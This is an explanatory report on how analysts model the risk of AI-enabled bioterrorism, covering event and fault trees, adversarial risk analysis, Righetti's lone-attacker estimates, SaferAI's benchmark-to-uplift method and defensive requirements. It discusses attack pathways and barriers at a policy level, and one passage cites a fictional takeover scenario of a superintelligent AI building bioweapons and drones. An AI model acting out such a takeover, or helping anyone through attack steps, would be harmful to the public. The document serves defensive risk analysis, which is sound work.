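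An **event tree** starts from one event and branches forward. At each branch something either works or fails, and each path through the tree leads to a different outcome. In a reactor, the starting event might be a burst pipe, followed by branches for whether the emergency cooling starts, whether the operators respond and whether the containment building holds. To find the probability of a path on which every step must happen, the analyst multiplies:

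P(all steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A₂ | A₁) is the probability that the second step succeeds given that the first has. This may be very different from the probability that an average group would succeed at the second step. A group that has completed one difficult step has shown some competence, so it is probably more likely to complete the next.

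A **fault tree** works in the other direction, from an unwanted result back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analyst joins causes with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. For example, suppose health authorities miss an outbreak for a month only if doctors miss it AND sewage monitoring misses it. The monitoring misses it if the city has no sampling site OR if the test does not cover the pathogen. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that produce the result minimal cut sets. In one of the two here, doctors miss the outbreak and the city has no sampling site. In the other, doctors miss it and the test does not cover the pathogen. Both include the doctors' failure, so training doctors to spot the disease helps whichever fault the monitoring has.

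When several routes lead to the same result, the easiest method is to calculate the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from one:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

If three routes have a 10, 5 and 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 16 per cent. This formula assumes that the routes are independent and that the attacker can try all of them. Murray and colleagues have a separate rule, the CHOICE gate, for an attacker who has to commit to one route. The chance of success is then an average of the routes' chances, weighted by how likely the attacker is to pick each.

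Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to show the sequence of barriers and a fault tree to explain why each barrier might fail. Touzet and colleagues also describe the bow-tie, a diagram with a critical event in the middle, causes and preventive barriers on the left, and consequences and emergency measures on the right. For a biological attack, the critical event would naturally be the release of the agent.

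### The Munich story as an event tree

The story that Severance and colleagues describe follows a single path from a group's plans to a pandemic. The event tree for this story starts when a group that wants to cause mass harm makes a serious attempt, and it has four branches. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Branch | Chance of "yes" | Outcome if "no" | Share of all attempts |
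|---|---|---|---|
| Does the group obtain what it needs without anyone stopping it? | 50% | The attempt ends early | 50% |
| Does it produce an agent that works? | 10% | Technical failure | 45% |
| Does it release the agent before anyone intervenes? | 50% | The authorities prevent the attack | 2.5% |
| Does the disease spread beyond control? | 40% | Local outbreak | 1.5% |
| All four answers are "yes" | | Pandemic | 1% |

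The Munich exercise covered only the outcome in the bottom row. With these figures, 95 in 100 attempts end before the group has a working agent, and an exercise about one of those would have given participants little to respond to.

The tree also puts a limit on how much AI could raise the risk at each step. Help that raised the chance of successful production from 10 to 40 per cent would make a pandemic four times as likely. Help with obtaining materials could at most double the risk, because the chance of obtaining them is already 50 per cent.

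An analyst can sort the story's details by changing each one and checking whether any probability, or the amount of harm, would change.

| Detail | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The group includes trained microbiologists and virologists | Causal | Affects the chance of production |
| It poses as a synthetic biology start-up | Causal | Affects the chance that suppliers refuse |
| The virus gets past the immunity people already have | Causal | Affects spread and deaths |
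| The names KILL-9 and Ankovia, and the exact dates | Decoration | Changing them changes nothing else |
| Suppliers believe the cover story | Hidden assumption | Treats a barrier as certain to fail |
| Nobody stops the group before the release | Hidden assumption | Treats a barrier as certain to fail |
| The virus behaves as its designers intended | Hidden assumption | Skips the branch where technical failure occurs |
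| The group needed AI to succeed | Hidden assumption | Treats use of AI as uplift |

Severance and colleagues list their epidemic assumptions in an appendix, where readers can question them. Their assumptions about the attack are harder to notice because they appear as events in the plot. Of these, the assumption about AI matters most for AI policy. A group can use AI tools without needing them, so estimating uplift would require a second tree for the same group without those tools.

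It can be hard to tell whether a detail only serves the story or also belongs in the model. Members of KILL-9 expected to survive the pandemic on a self-sufficient rural compound. This expectation removes one reason not to release a contagious disease, so it could affect how many groups would try. Investigators also find that the group had drafted alternative plans. In a model, a second plan adds another route, which gives the group a better chance of success than the single path suggests.

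### Steps that share a cause

Analysts often treat steps as independent because it makes the arithmetic easier. If two independent steps each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1 per cent. But suppose both depend on the same specialist. There is a 20 per cent chance that the specialist is good enough, in which case each step works half the time, and otherwise both fail. Each step still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of completing both is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which is five times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

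Assuming independence has the opposite effect for alternative routes, where it overstates the risk. Two independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 19 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If both rely on the same specialist, that chance falls to 15 per cent, because both routes fail if the specialist is weak.

A **Bayesian network** lets the analyst include this dependence. Each variable is a point in a diagram, and arrows run from causes to the things they affect. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In the example, an arrow runs from the specialist's skill to each of the two steps. The analyst can update the network with evidence. If police learn that the group has completed one step, the specialist must be good enough, so the chance of the other step rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

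An AI system can be a shared cause in the same way. Jackson and colleagues point out that LLMs' abilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps with one part of an attack probably helps with others. An analyst who treats the parts as independent will understate the chance that one user gets help with all of them.

Modelling every dependence is impractical. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and rare attacks provide hardly any data to fill it. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent a defence that changes the attack, which then changes the defence.

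Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network built largely from small trees. Two simplifications probably make their estimates too low. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they expect more people to try if success becomes more likely. They also set the term for unlisted routes to zero. This term is the counterpart of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

### Starting from a list of hazards

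Analysts who start from stories tend to model dangers that somebody has already imagined vividly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead has assessors start by working through a taxonomy of the features of an AI system that might contribute to harm. The taxonomy's four headings cover what the system can do, what it knows, what gives it access to the world, and which parts of society it could affect.

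The assessors take one feature at a time, suppose it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and consider what new harm would become possible. They look for harm from incompetence as well as from ability, since a system that plans well but misjudges consequences can be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. They also consider how a small harm could grow. A biased diagnostic system might do limited damage in one hospital, but much more if many hospitals adopted similar systems and doctors came to rely on them.

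The assessors then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because exact figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. For likelihood, according to Murray and colleagues, the framework suggests a formula with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

This is the same multiplication as in an event tree, with fewer steps. Tests of an AI model can inform the first factor. The second covers who the attackers are and what they want, and the third covers everything from obtaining materials to the public health response. Invented values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02 give 1 in 10,000, a figure two analysts could agree on while disagreeing about every barrier in the scenario.

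Wisakanto and colleagues accept the loss of detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues think the approach may leave analysts with too many scenarios to choose from. They accept less coverage in exchange for steps that experts can estimate.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, combines a general classification with specific stories. Chin describes six kinds of catastrophe along seven dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether its causes act in sequence or feed back on one another. Each kind has a pathway from hazard to event to consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with relevant abilities, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The pathway helps show where safeguards could go,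 whether early, to limit what the AI model can do, or late, to limit the epidemic. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, so the result is a threat model and not yet a risk model.

Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, Chin classes the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", which the paper defines as harm that falls mainly on those directly involved in the chain of activity, but a pandemic would mostly harm people outside that chain.

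The classification does not remove the need for stories either. Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction. Chin concedes that some readers may find the exact route unrealistic, but says that people who discuss this danger mostly want to prevent such an AI from existing or ensure it shares human preferences. In that case the drones do not matter to the argument. It depends on how likely anyone is to build such a system and lose control of it, and the story provides no evidence about either.

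### Attackers who choose

The best-known attempt to model bioterrorism in this way came from the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and the department completed the first, which covered 28 pathogens and toxins, in 2006. The department used an event tree of 17 steps, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent and the authorities' chances of stopping them. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, and analysts combined these with casualty estimates to compare the risks from different agents.

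The department asked the National Research Council, part of the American national academies, to review the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it. The committee objected mainly that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. A terrorist, unlike a reactor valve that fails by chance, can watch what defenders do and attack where they are weak.

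Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders think a group has a 70 per cent chance of choosing route A and a 30 per cent chance of choosing route B. Route A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and route B 8 per cent, so the overall chance of success is 9.4 per cent. The government then protects route A and cuts its success rate to 1 per cent. If the analyst keeps the old probabilities of choice, the overall chance falls to 3.1 per cent, and the protection seems to have removed two-thirds of the risk. But a group that notices the new defence will choose route B, which still succeeds 8 per cent of the time, so the real reduction is about 15 per cent. For AI safeguards, route B might be a rival company's chatbot or a model that anyone can download.

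The committee also objected that the department's scaled results showed relative risks but hid their absolute size. If a new programme halved the risk from every agent, the relative figures would not change.

As an alternative, the committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who pursue their own goals. In a decision tree drawn from the attacker's side, the analyst works out which option serves the attacker best and assumes the attacker takes it. The analyst assigns probabilities only to events the attacker does not control, such as whether the weapon works.

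Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed a version in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack. If the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender's problem before the attack has this form:

choose the defence d that minimises [ the maximum over attacks a of E(harm | d, a) ]

Here E is the expected harm. In the two-route example, once route A is safe, any further money should go to route B, no matter how unlikely the experts thought it was.

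Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of event trees. A probability assigned to a terrorist's choice can express the defender's uncertainty about a deliberate choice, and need not mean that the terrorist chooses at random. This fits Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability as a degree of confidence. Analysts can also use a model of the attacker's goals to set these probabilities. They concluded that no single method was likely to be enough.

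Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers may have information that defenders lack, for instance because they have researched several options before choosing one. Even a careful expert's probabilities can therefore be a poor guide to what the attackers will do.

Ezell and colleagues are right that deliberate choices can have probabilities, but analysts must estimate those probabilities again for each defence they consider. The alternative models assume that attackers know their options and choose well, but Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures and al-Qaeda's interest in its enemies' warnings suggest that real groups do not always compare their options carefully. In the two-route example, the figure is 3.1 per cent if the group ignores the new defence and 8 per cent if it responds perfectly, and a government would do better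 to consider both figures than to rely on one.

Most AI risk models have not solved this problem. Jackson and colleagues observe that these models usually show one likely attack against a fixed defence, although both sides adapt, sometimes within a single attack. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But attackers use what they learn from each failure to design the next attempt, so the real chance may be higher.

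Analysts could build such responses into a model, but each one adds more quantities to estimate. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

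## Where do the probabilities come from?

The event tree for the Munich story used invented probabilities. Real ones are hard to find, because no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. Analysts estimate them from related statistics, such as how many people have biology degrees or how often assassination plots fail, and from specialists' judgement.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic, and how much AI could raise that probability. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, defines a lone attacker as an individual or a group of up to five people acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His figures exclude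 attacks by states and larger groups such as KILL-9, so the total risk from biological attacks would be higher.

The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Number of people with a given level of education and enough money |
| L | Share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered |
| O | Share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as obtaining materials and avoiding arrest |
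| R | Share of those who would try in a given year |
| E | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic |
| D | Deaths if it does |

Righetti works out the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the attempt.

He then supposes that AI systems cross two thresholds, which he calls "AI Lab Coach" and "AI Ops Coach". AI crosses the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial shows that its help adds ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months. It crosses the operational threshold if it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

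Righetti puts the probability of such an epidemic without AI help at 0.15 per cent a year. His 90 per cent interval, the range he thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds new safeguards, he estimates that the probability would rise to about 1.0 per cent a year, with an interval from 0.15 to about 13 per cent, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

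### Reproducing the sum

A reader can check most of this with a calculator. The table uses the values from Righetti's summary. A figure after an arrow applies once AI has crossed both thresholds.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: could manage the practical side | 67% | 33% | 33% |
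| Able to attack (A × L × O) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| R: would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0087 releases a year without AI help and 0.069 with it. Righetti puts E at 20 per cent in both cases, so the probability of an epidemic is about 0.17 per cent a year without AI help and 1.4 per cent with it.

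Righetti's summary labels O as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", the reverse of the label used here. But in the body of his report he defines O as the percentage who succeed, and explains that he gave trained biologists the higher figure because they can overcome practical obstacles more easily. The label in the summary must therefore be a mistake. Anyone who followed it would still get 0.17 per cent without AI, but would get 2.4 per cent with AI.

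The value of O for people without a PhD also varies within the report. The summary gives 33 per cent, the results tables give 26 per cent, and the discussion of O settles on 50 per cent. With AI help, the corresponding annual probabilities are 1.4, 1.1 and 2.0 per cent. These differences are small compared with an interval of 0.15 to 13 per cent, but the choice of value can still change the published risk estimate by nearly a factor of two.

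The calculation also shows how AI would change who the likely attackers are. Without AI, trained biologists account for about 70 per cent of expected releases, though they make up less than 0.1 per cent of the people counted. With AI, STEM graduates account for 63 per cent of expected releases.

Only about a third of the increase comes from the effect the laboratory trial would measure. If AI raised L for STEM graduates from 1 to 11 per cent and changed nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic would be about 0.57 per cent. The rest depends on Righetti's judgement that the same AI would double L for trained biologists and raise it tenfold for everyone else, and that people without a PhD would be twice as willing to try once the task became easier. These are reasonable guesses, but a trial on STEM graduates would not test them.

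Righetti keeps O the same even though the operational threshold concerns exactly this step. He reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus without help are unusually able, so they would probably manage the practical side too. With AI, less exceptional graduates would also get that far, and he assumes that the AI's operational advice would roughly make up for their lower ability.

### Why the medians do not multiply

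Multiplying single values gives 0.17 and 1.4 per cent, but Righetti's tables show 0.15 and 1.05 per cent because he gives each parameter a range and runs a **Monte Carlo simulation**. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and records the result. After 100,000 repetitions, he reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of results.

The median of a product is usually not the product of the medians. Suppose that two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12. Each has a median of 2, and 2 × 2 is 4, but the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 12, 12, 24, 24 and 144, and their median is 12. The average of a product does equal the product of the averages when the factors are independent. In this example, each factor has an average of 5, and the nine products have an average of 25.

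Righetti's point values seem to mix midpoints and averages. For trained biologists, he puts R at 0.3 per million, in a range of 0.03 to 3. This is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, which is where the median of a skewed range would normally be. But he puts L for the same group at 20 per cent, in a range of 5 to 50 per cent, and the midpoint calculated the same way would be about 16 per cent. A product that includes some averages will tend to be higher than the simulated median, as it is here.

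The choice between median and average matters for policy, because an official who doesn't know whether the annual risk is 0.02 or 1.4 per cent, and needs one probability to act on, should use the average over all the possibilities. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for quantities with a long upper tail, Righetti's intervals imply averages of roughly 0.4 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it, both more than twice his medians. The 2,000 expected deaths are also a median, whereas multiplying 0.15 per cent by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750.

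### The evidence for each parameter

Righetti's best data are for the number of people (A) and the number of deaths (D). For A, he starts with American statistics on degrees, adjusts them for age and wealth, and scales them up to the world. For D, he uses studies of natural epidemics, some of which go back to 1600. Even with these data, the average number of deaths depends on a few extreme cases. Most of the estimates he compares imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these estimates to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

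Righetti estimates O by analogy. Only two of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, and he treats this 6 per cent as a lower bound because presidents are so well guarded. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded. He treats this 78 per cent as an upper bound because the thieves had more resources and the cases may have been selected for their success. A closer analogy is a database of terrorist plots that lists 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon, ten of whom obtained one. Righetti then raises his estimate because O applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory.

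Experts disagree strongly about L. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. One earlier study put the success rate of highly skilled people at 55 to 75 per cent. The median answers to a survey Righetti helped to run imply about 11 per cent, and he chose 20 per cent for L.

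L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that 32 per cent of those who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. He based this on terrorist plots and the survey, and used diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions as a rough check. Yet according to the survey's median answers, people who persist for at least a year account for 63 per cent of STEM graduates' overall chance of success. AI would therefore have to help people who now give up after three to six months, since most novices are in that group. A randomised laboratory trial with novices has since begun to test this claim.

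R has much weaker support. Righetti counts about two cases in 30 years in which a STEM graduate who pursued a weapon might have chosen a contagious agent if one had been available. This gives a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. He also supposes that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as common as Americans' attempts to assassinate their president, which gives 0.1 per million. For STEM graduates he settles on 0.03. Some of the survey's answers were as high as 100 per million, but he suspects those respondents misread the question.

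For E, Righetti multiplies a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker would identify it, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then spread. This gives 16 per cent, which he rounds to 20. He leaves out much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. This is sensible, but most readers have to take the number on trust. Survey respondents split into two camps on whether a suitable design exists, so a value in the middle is a compromise that few of them held.

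In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers discover a new virus that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises E to 30 per cent and D to 10 million. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from D, which illustrates the earlier distinction between AI that brings existing capabilities to more people and AI that makes the worst outcome worse.

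### What other forecasters estimated

The survey behind several of these inputs was a joint effort with the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who took part did not see Righetti's own estimates. Williams and colleagues (2025) report in the institute's account of the survey that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The respondents also forecast when LLMs would match the virologists, and that part of the survey can be checked.

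In the survey, the median estimate fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent when the experts assumed compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections against the misuse of AI models. They therefore expected these measures to remove nearly all of the added risk, though the survey did not test either measure.

Righetti also asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review his model. The experts included Rocco Casagrande, who had brought the test tubes to the White House, and Kathleen Vogel, who had written about whether biological threats were a "phantom menace". The reviewers gave a range for each parameter, saw the model's result and then made an overall judgement, which could differ from it. The median reviewer put the annual risk at 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. The median estimates of expected deaths were 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it.

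| Estimate | Event | Without AI help | With AI help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |

The three ratios are close, but they are not independent. Righetti used the survey to set his parameters, his reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and the five superforecasters among them had already taken part in the survey. The medians also hide a good deal of disagreement. For some parameters, two reviewers gave 90 per cent intervals that did not overlap, so at least one of them was badly overconfident.

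### From a benchmark score to a risk estimate

Righetti's estimates of the risk with AI help apply only to systems that cross particular thresholds. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI want a model that estimates the risk from an AI system at any level of ability, so that nobody has to start again when a new system appears. The last four steps of their method produce the numbers.

In Step 3, the team sets the **baseline** by estimating every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The estimates draw on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews them. To test this review, the team gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, but they had warned him that some figures might be false, which weakens the test. Some of his objections were also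 mild. When the team had changed a figure from 50 to 85 per cent, he called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60. They published no comments from him on the nine genuine figures, so readers cannot tell whether he would have objected to those too.

In step 4, the team chooses **indicators** of what an AI system can do. In the team's view, the most comprehensive evidence comes from uplift studies and from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system behave harmfully. But both are expensive and their results apply only to the system tested, so the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that any AI system can attempt. It looks for benchmarks that the best systems cannot yet complete, ranks the tasks by difficulty and matches each parameter to the most relevant benchmark. The match is often imperfect because a benchmark task tests a skill in isolation, while a real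 attack requires people to combine many skills against a defender.

In step 5, experts estimate the **uplift** at each level of ability. They suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate the parameter for attackers who have that system. Repeating this for about five tasks gives one point per task on a curve relating benchmark score to risk. The team skips a few parameters that AI could hardly change, such as a step's success rate when it is already above 85 per cent.

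The experts follow the **IDEA protocol**, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the scenario alone and makes a private estimate, with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the results, especially where the estimates differ most.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

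Experts answer the first round privately so that a confident speaker cannot influence everyone at the start. They do not have to agree at the end. The order of the questions is also meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to put a narrow range around it. Experts therefore give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes.

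Getting estimates from experts can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, so the team also tried replacing the experts with an LLM that played five specialists with different backgrounds. This takes much less effort, but the simulated specialists are likely to share the LLM's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people.

### Combining the answers

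Step 6 turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the team uses the **Beta distribution**, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Its height at a probability *p* is proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the shape of the Beta distribution. Suppose an expert thinks a step has a 10 per cent chance of success and is about 80 per cent sure that the true figure lies between 5 and 20 per cent. A distribution with *a* = 4 and *b* = 28 fits this well. It peaks at 10 per cent and has about 83 per cent of its area between 5 and 20 per cent. Its average, a/(a+b), is 12.5 per cent, which is higher than the expert's best guess because the true figure could be further above 10 per cent than below it.

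Quantities such as the number of attackers can exceed 1, so the team models them with the PERT distribution, a stretched version of the beta distribution. Its average is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, divided by six. If an expert thinks 20 attackers is most likely but considers anything from 10 to 90 possible, the average is (10 + 80 + 90) / 6, or 30.

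The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as in Righetti's model, but in each run it picks one expert at random and draws every parameter from that person's distributions. Suppose that one expert gives each of two steps a 10 per cent chance and another gives each a 50 per cent chance. Their estimates for completing both steps are 1 and 25 per cent, which average 13 per cent. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 30 per cent per step, and only 9 per cent for both. Keeping each expert's answers together accounts for the fact that a person who thinks one step is easy often thinks the others are too.

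The experts estimate only the average of each parameter, so the simulation reflects uncertainty about that average but not how much individual attacks might vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and advise modelling such events separately. Pandemics are one example.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. But the nine human experts estimated uplift for only one of the models, and the team used simulated experts for the rest. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they often predicted much less uplift and were less uncertain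 than the people they imitated. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. If that caution is right for cyberattacks, which happen every day, it applies even more to engineered pandemics.

### How far to trust the inputs

Most of these models treat many of their parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler risk models often do so even where one step clearly depends on another. Modellers assume independence because experts already struggle to estimate the parameters, and the possible links between parameters soon outnumber the parameters.

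Assuming that errors in a model's parameters are independent can make an interval look much too narrow. Suppose a model multiplies five parameters, each of which might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and for lognormal distributions the product might be wrong by a factor of about 12. If the errors all go the same way because the analyst misjudges how capable terrorists are in general, the factor is 3⁵, or 243.

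Righetti accounts for some of these links. He raises O because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable, and he raises R when AI makes success more likely. But he makes both changes by judgement rather than building the links into the simulation, so his intervals probably leave out some of the uncertainty. His results show how much the links can matter. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only L for STEM graduates rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only R for that group rises to 1 per million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

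Expert judgement about terrorism also has a discouraging history. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which, as Righetti reports, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No such catastrophe occurred in that period, and the survey is now a standard example of exaggerated fear, though not a conclusive one. Insurgents in Iraq set off several chlorine bombs in 2007, so whether the predicted attack happened depends on what counts as an attack. Even if those bombs do not count, an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time.

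Forecasts of much rarer events are even harder to check. If the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of a decade without one is 98.5 per cent. At 1.05 per cent a year, it is still 90 per cent. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be very weak evidence of which figure was right.

### Uses of an uncertain estimate

An uncertain model can still support comparisons. Righetti's two intervals overlap so much that the top of the interval without AI is higher than his central estimate with AI. But most of the uncertainty comes from parameters such as R and E, which affect both estimates in the same way, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If people are ten times as willing to attack as Righetti thinks, both estimates are about ten times too low, but the ratio between them hardly changes.

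The same is true of safeguards. If a measure halves O for every group and doesn't change how many people try, it halves the risk, whether R is 0.03 or 3 per million. A government can therefore rank measures without knowing the absolute risk. But it needs the absolute risk to decide how much to spend on them or whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and an interval of 0.15 to 13 per cent is of limited help for those decisions.

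Writing down the numbers also helps people find out why they disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI-enabled bioterrorism is a serious threat may discover that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only about how many people want to cause an epidemic. They can enter their own values in Righetti's model, which is available as an online calculator. Murray and colleagues add that a number can be proved wrong, unlike a word such as "significant". If their model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and yearly losses stay the same, they will know that the model needs correcting.

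For biological attacks, the model can show which research would help most. A laboratory trial can narrow the range for L, and suppliers can test their own checks to improve the estimate of O. No experiment can measure R, but governments may have better evidence than the public does. For one toxin, Righetti found about 0.3 publicly recorded incidents a year in the United States, while some of the specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year actually had such plans.

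## How does a scenario become a requirement for public defences?

A risk estimate can help a government choose which defences to pay for, but officials still have to decide how well each defence must work. A government can't order "protection from KILL-9", but it can require a DNA supplier to verify its customers, or a health agency to report a strange outbreak within a day. Such instructions are **defensive requirements**, which state a level of performance and come with a test that can show the safeguard has failed. "Strengthen disease surveillance" is not a defensive requirement, because no test could show that anyone had failed to meet it.

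### From story to test

A complete requirement has seven parts. The table shows them for an anthrax attack on an American city, using a target that the CDC set in 2004 under its Cities Readiness Initiative.

| Part | Meaning | Anthrax example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step | A point at which the story could end differently | People have inhaled spores but are not yet ill |
| Barrier | Something that could stop the harm there | Antibiotics |
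| Performance claim | What the defenders say they can do | Hand out antibiotics to the whole population |
| Test | A way to check the claim | Timed drills at the sites that hand them out |
| Pass mark | The result that counts as success | Everyone served within 48 hours of the decision to start |
| Owner | Whoever answers for a failure | Local health departments, with federal supplies |
| Date of revision | When somebody must look at it again | After each round of drills |

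Officials can break the pass mark into smaller targets that are easier to test. Suppose a city of one million people has 50 sites, and the drugs take 12 hours to arrive from the national stockpile. The sites then have 36 hours, so each must serve about 560 people an hour. Officials can time one site with volunteers, but volunteers are calmer than a frightened crowd. A fast site also does not help if the drugs arrive late.

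The probability of an attack affects whether the city should pay for the sites, but it isn't used in this calculation. Once the city has decided to pay, the size and speed of the attack determine what the sites must do. AI developers set capability thresholds for their models in a similar way, but the methods below come from public agencies, which have been writing such requirements for much longer.

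### Planning scenarios and stockpiles

After the September 2001 attacks, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios so that every American agency would prepare for the same disasters. They included a nuclear explosion, an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic and a major hurricane. Officials listed about 1,600 tasks that responders would have to carry out across the scenarios and grouped them into 37 capabilities, such as mass care and laboratory testing. So few capabilities could cover so many events because many tasks recur from one disaster to the next. But 12 of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and Hurricane Katrina still overwhelmed the authorities in August 2005 even though a hurricane was on the list.

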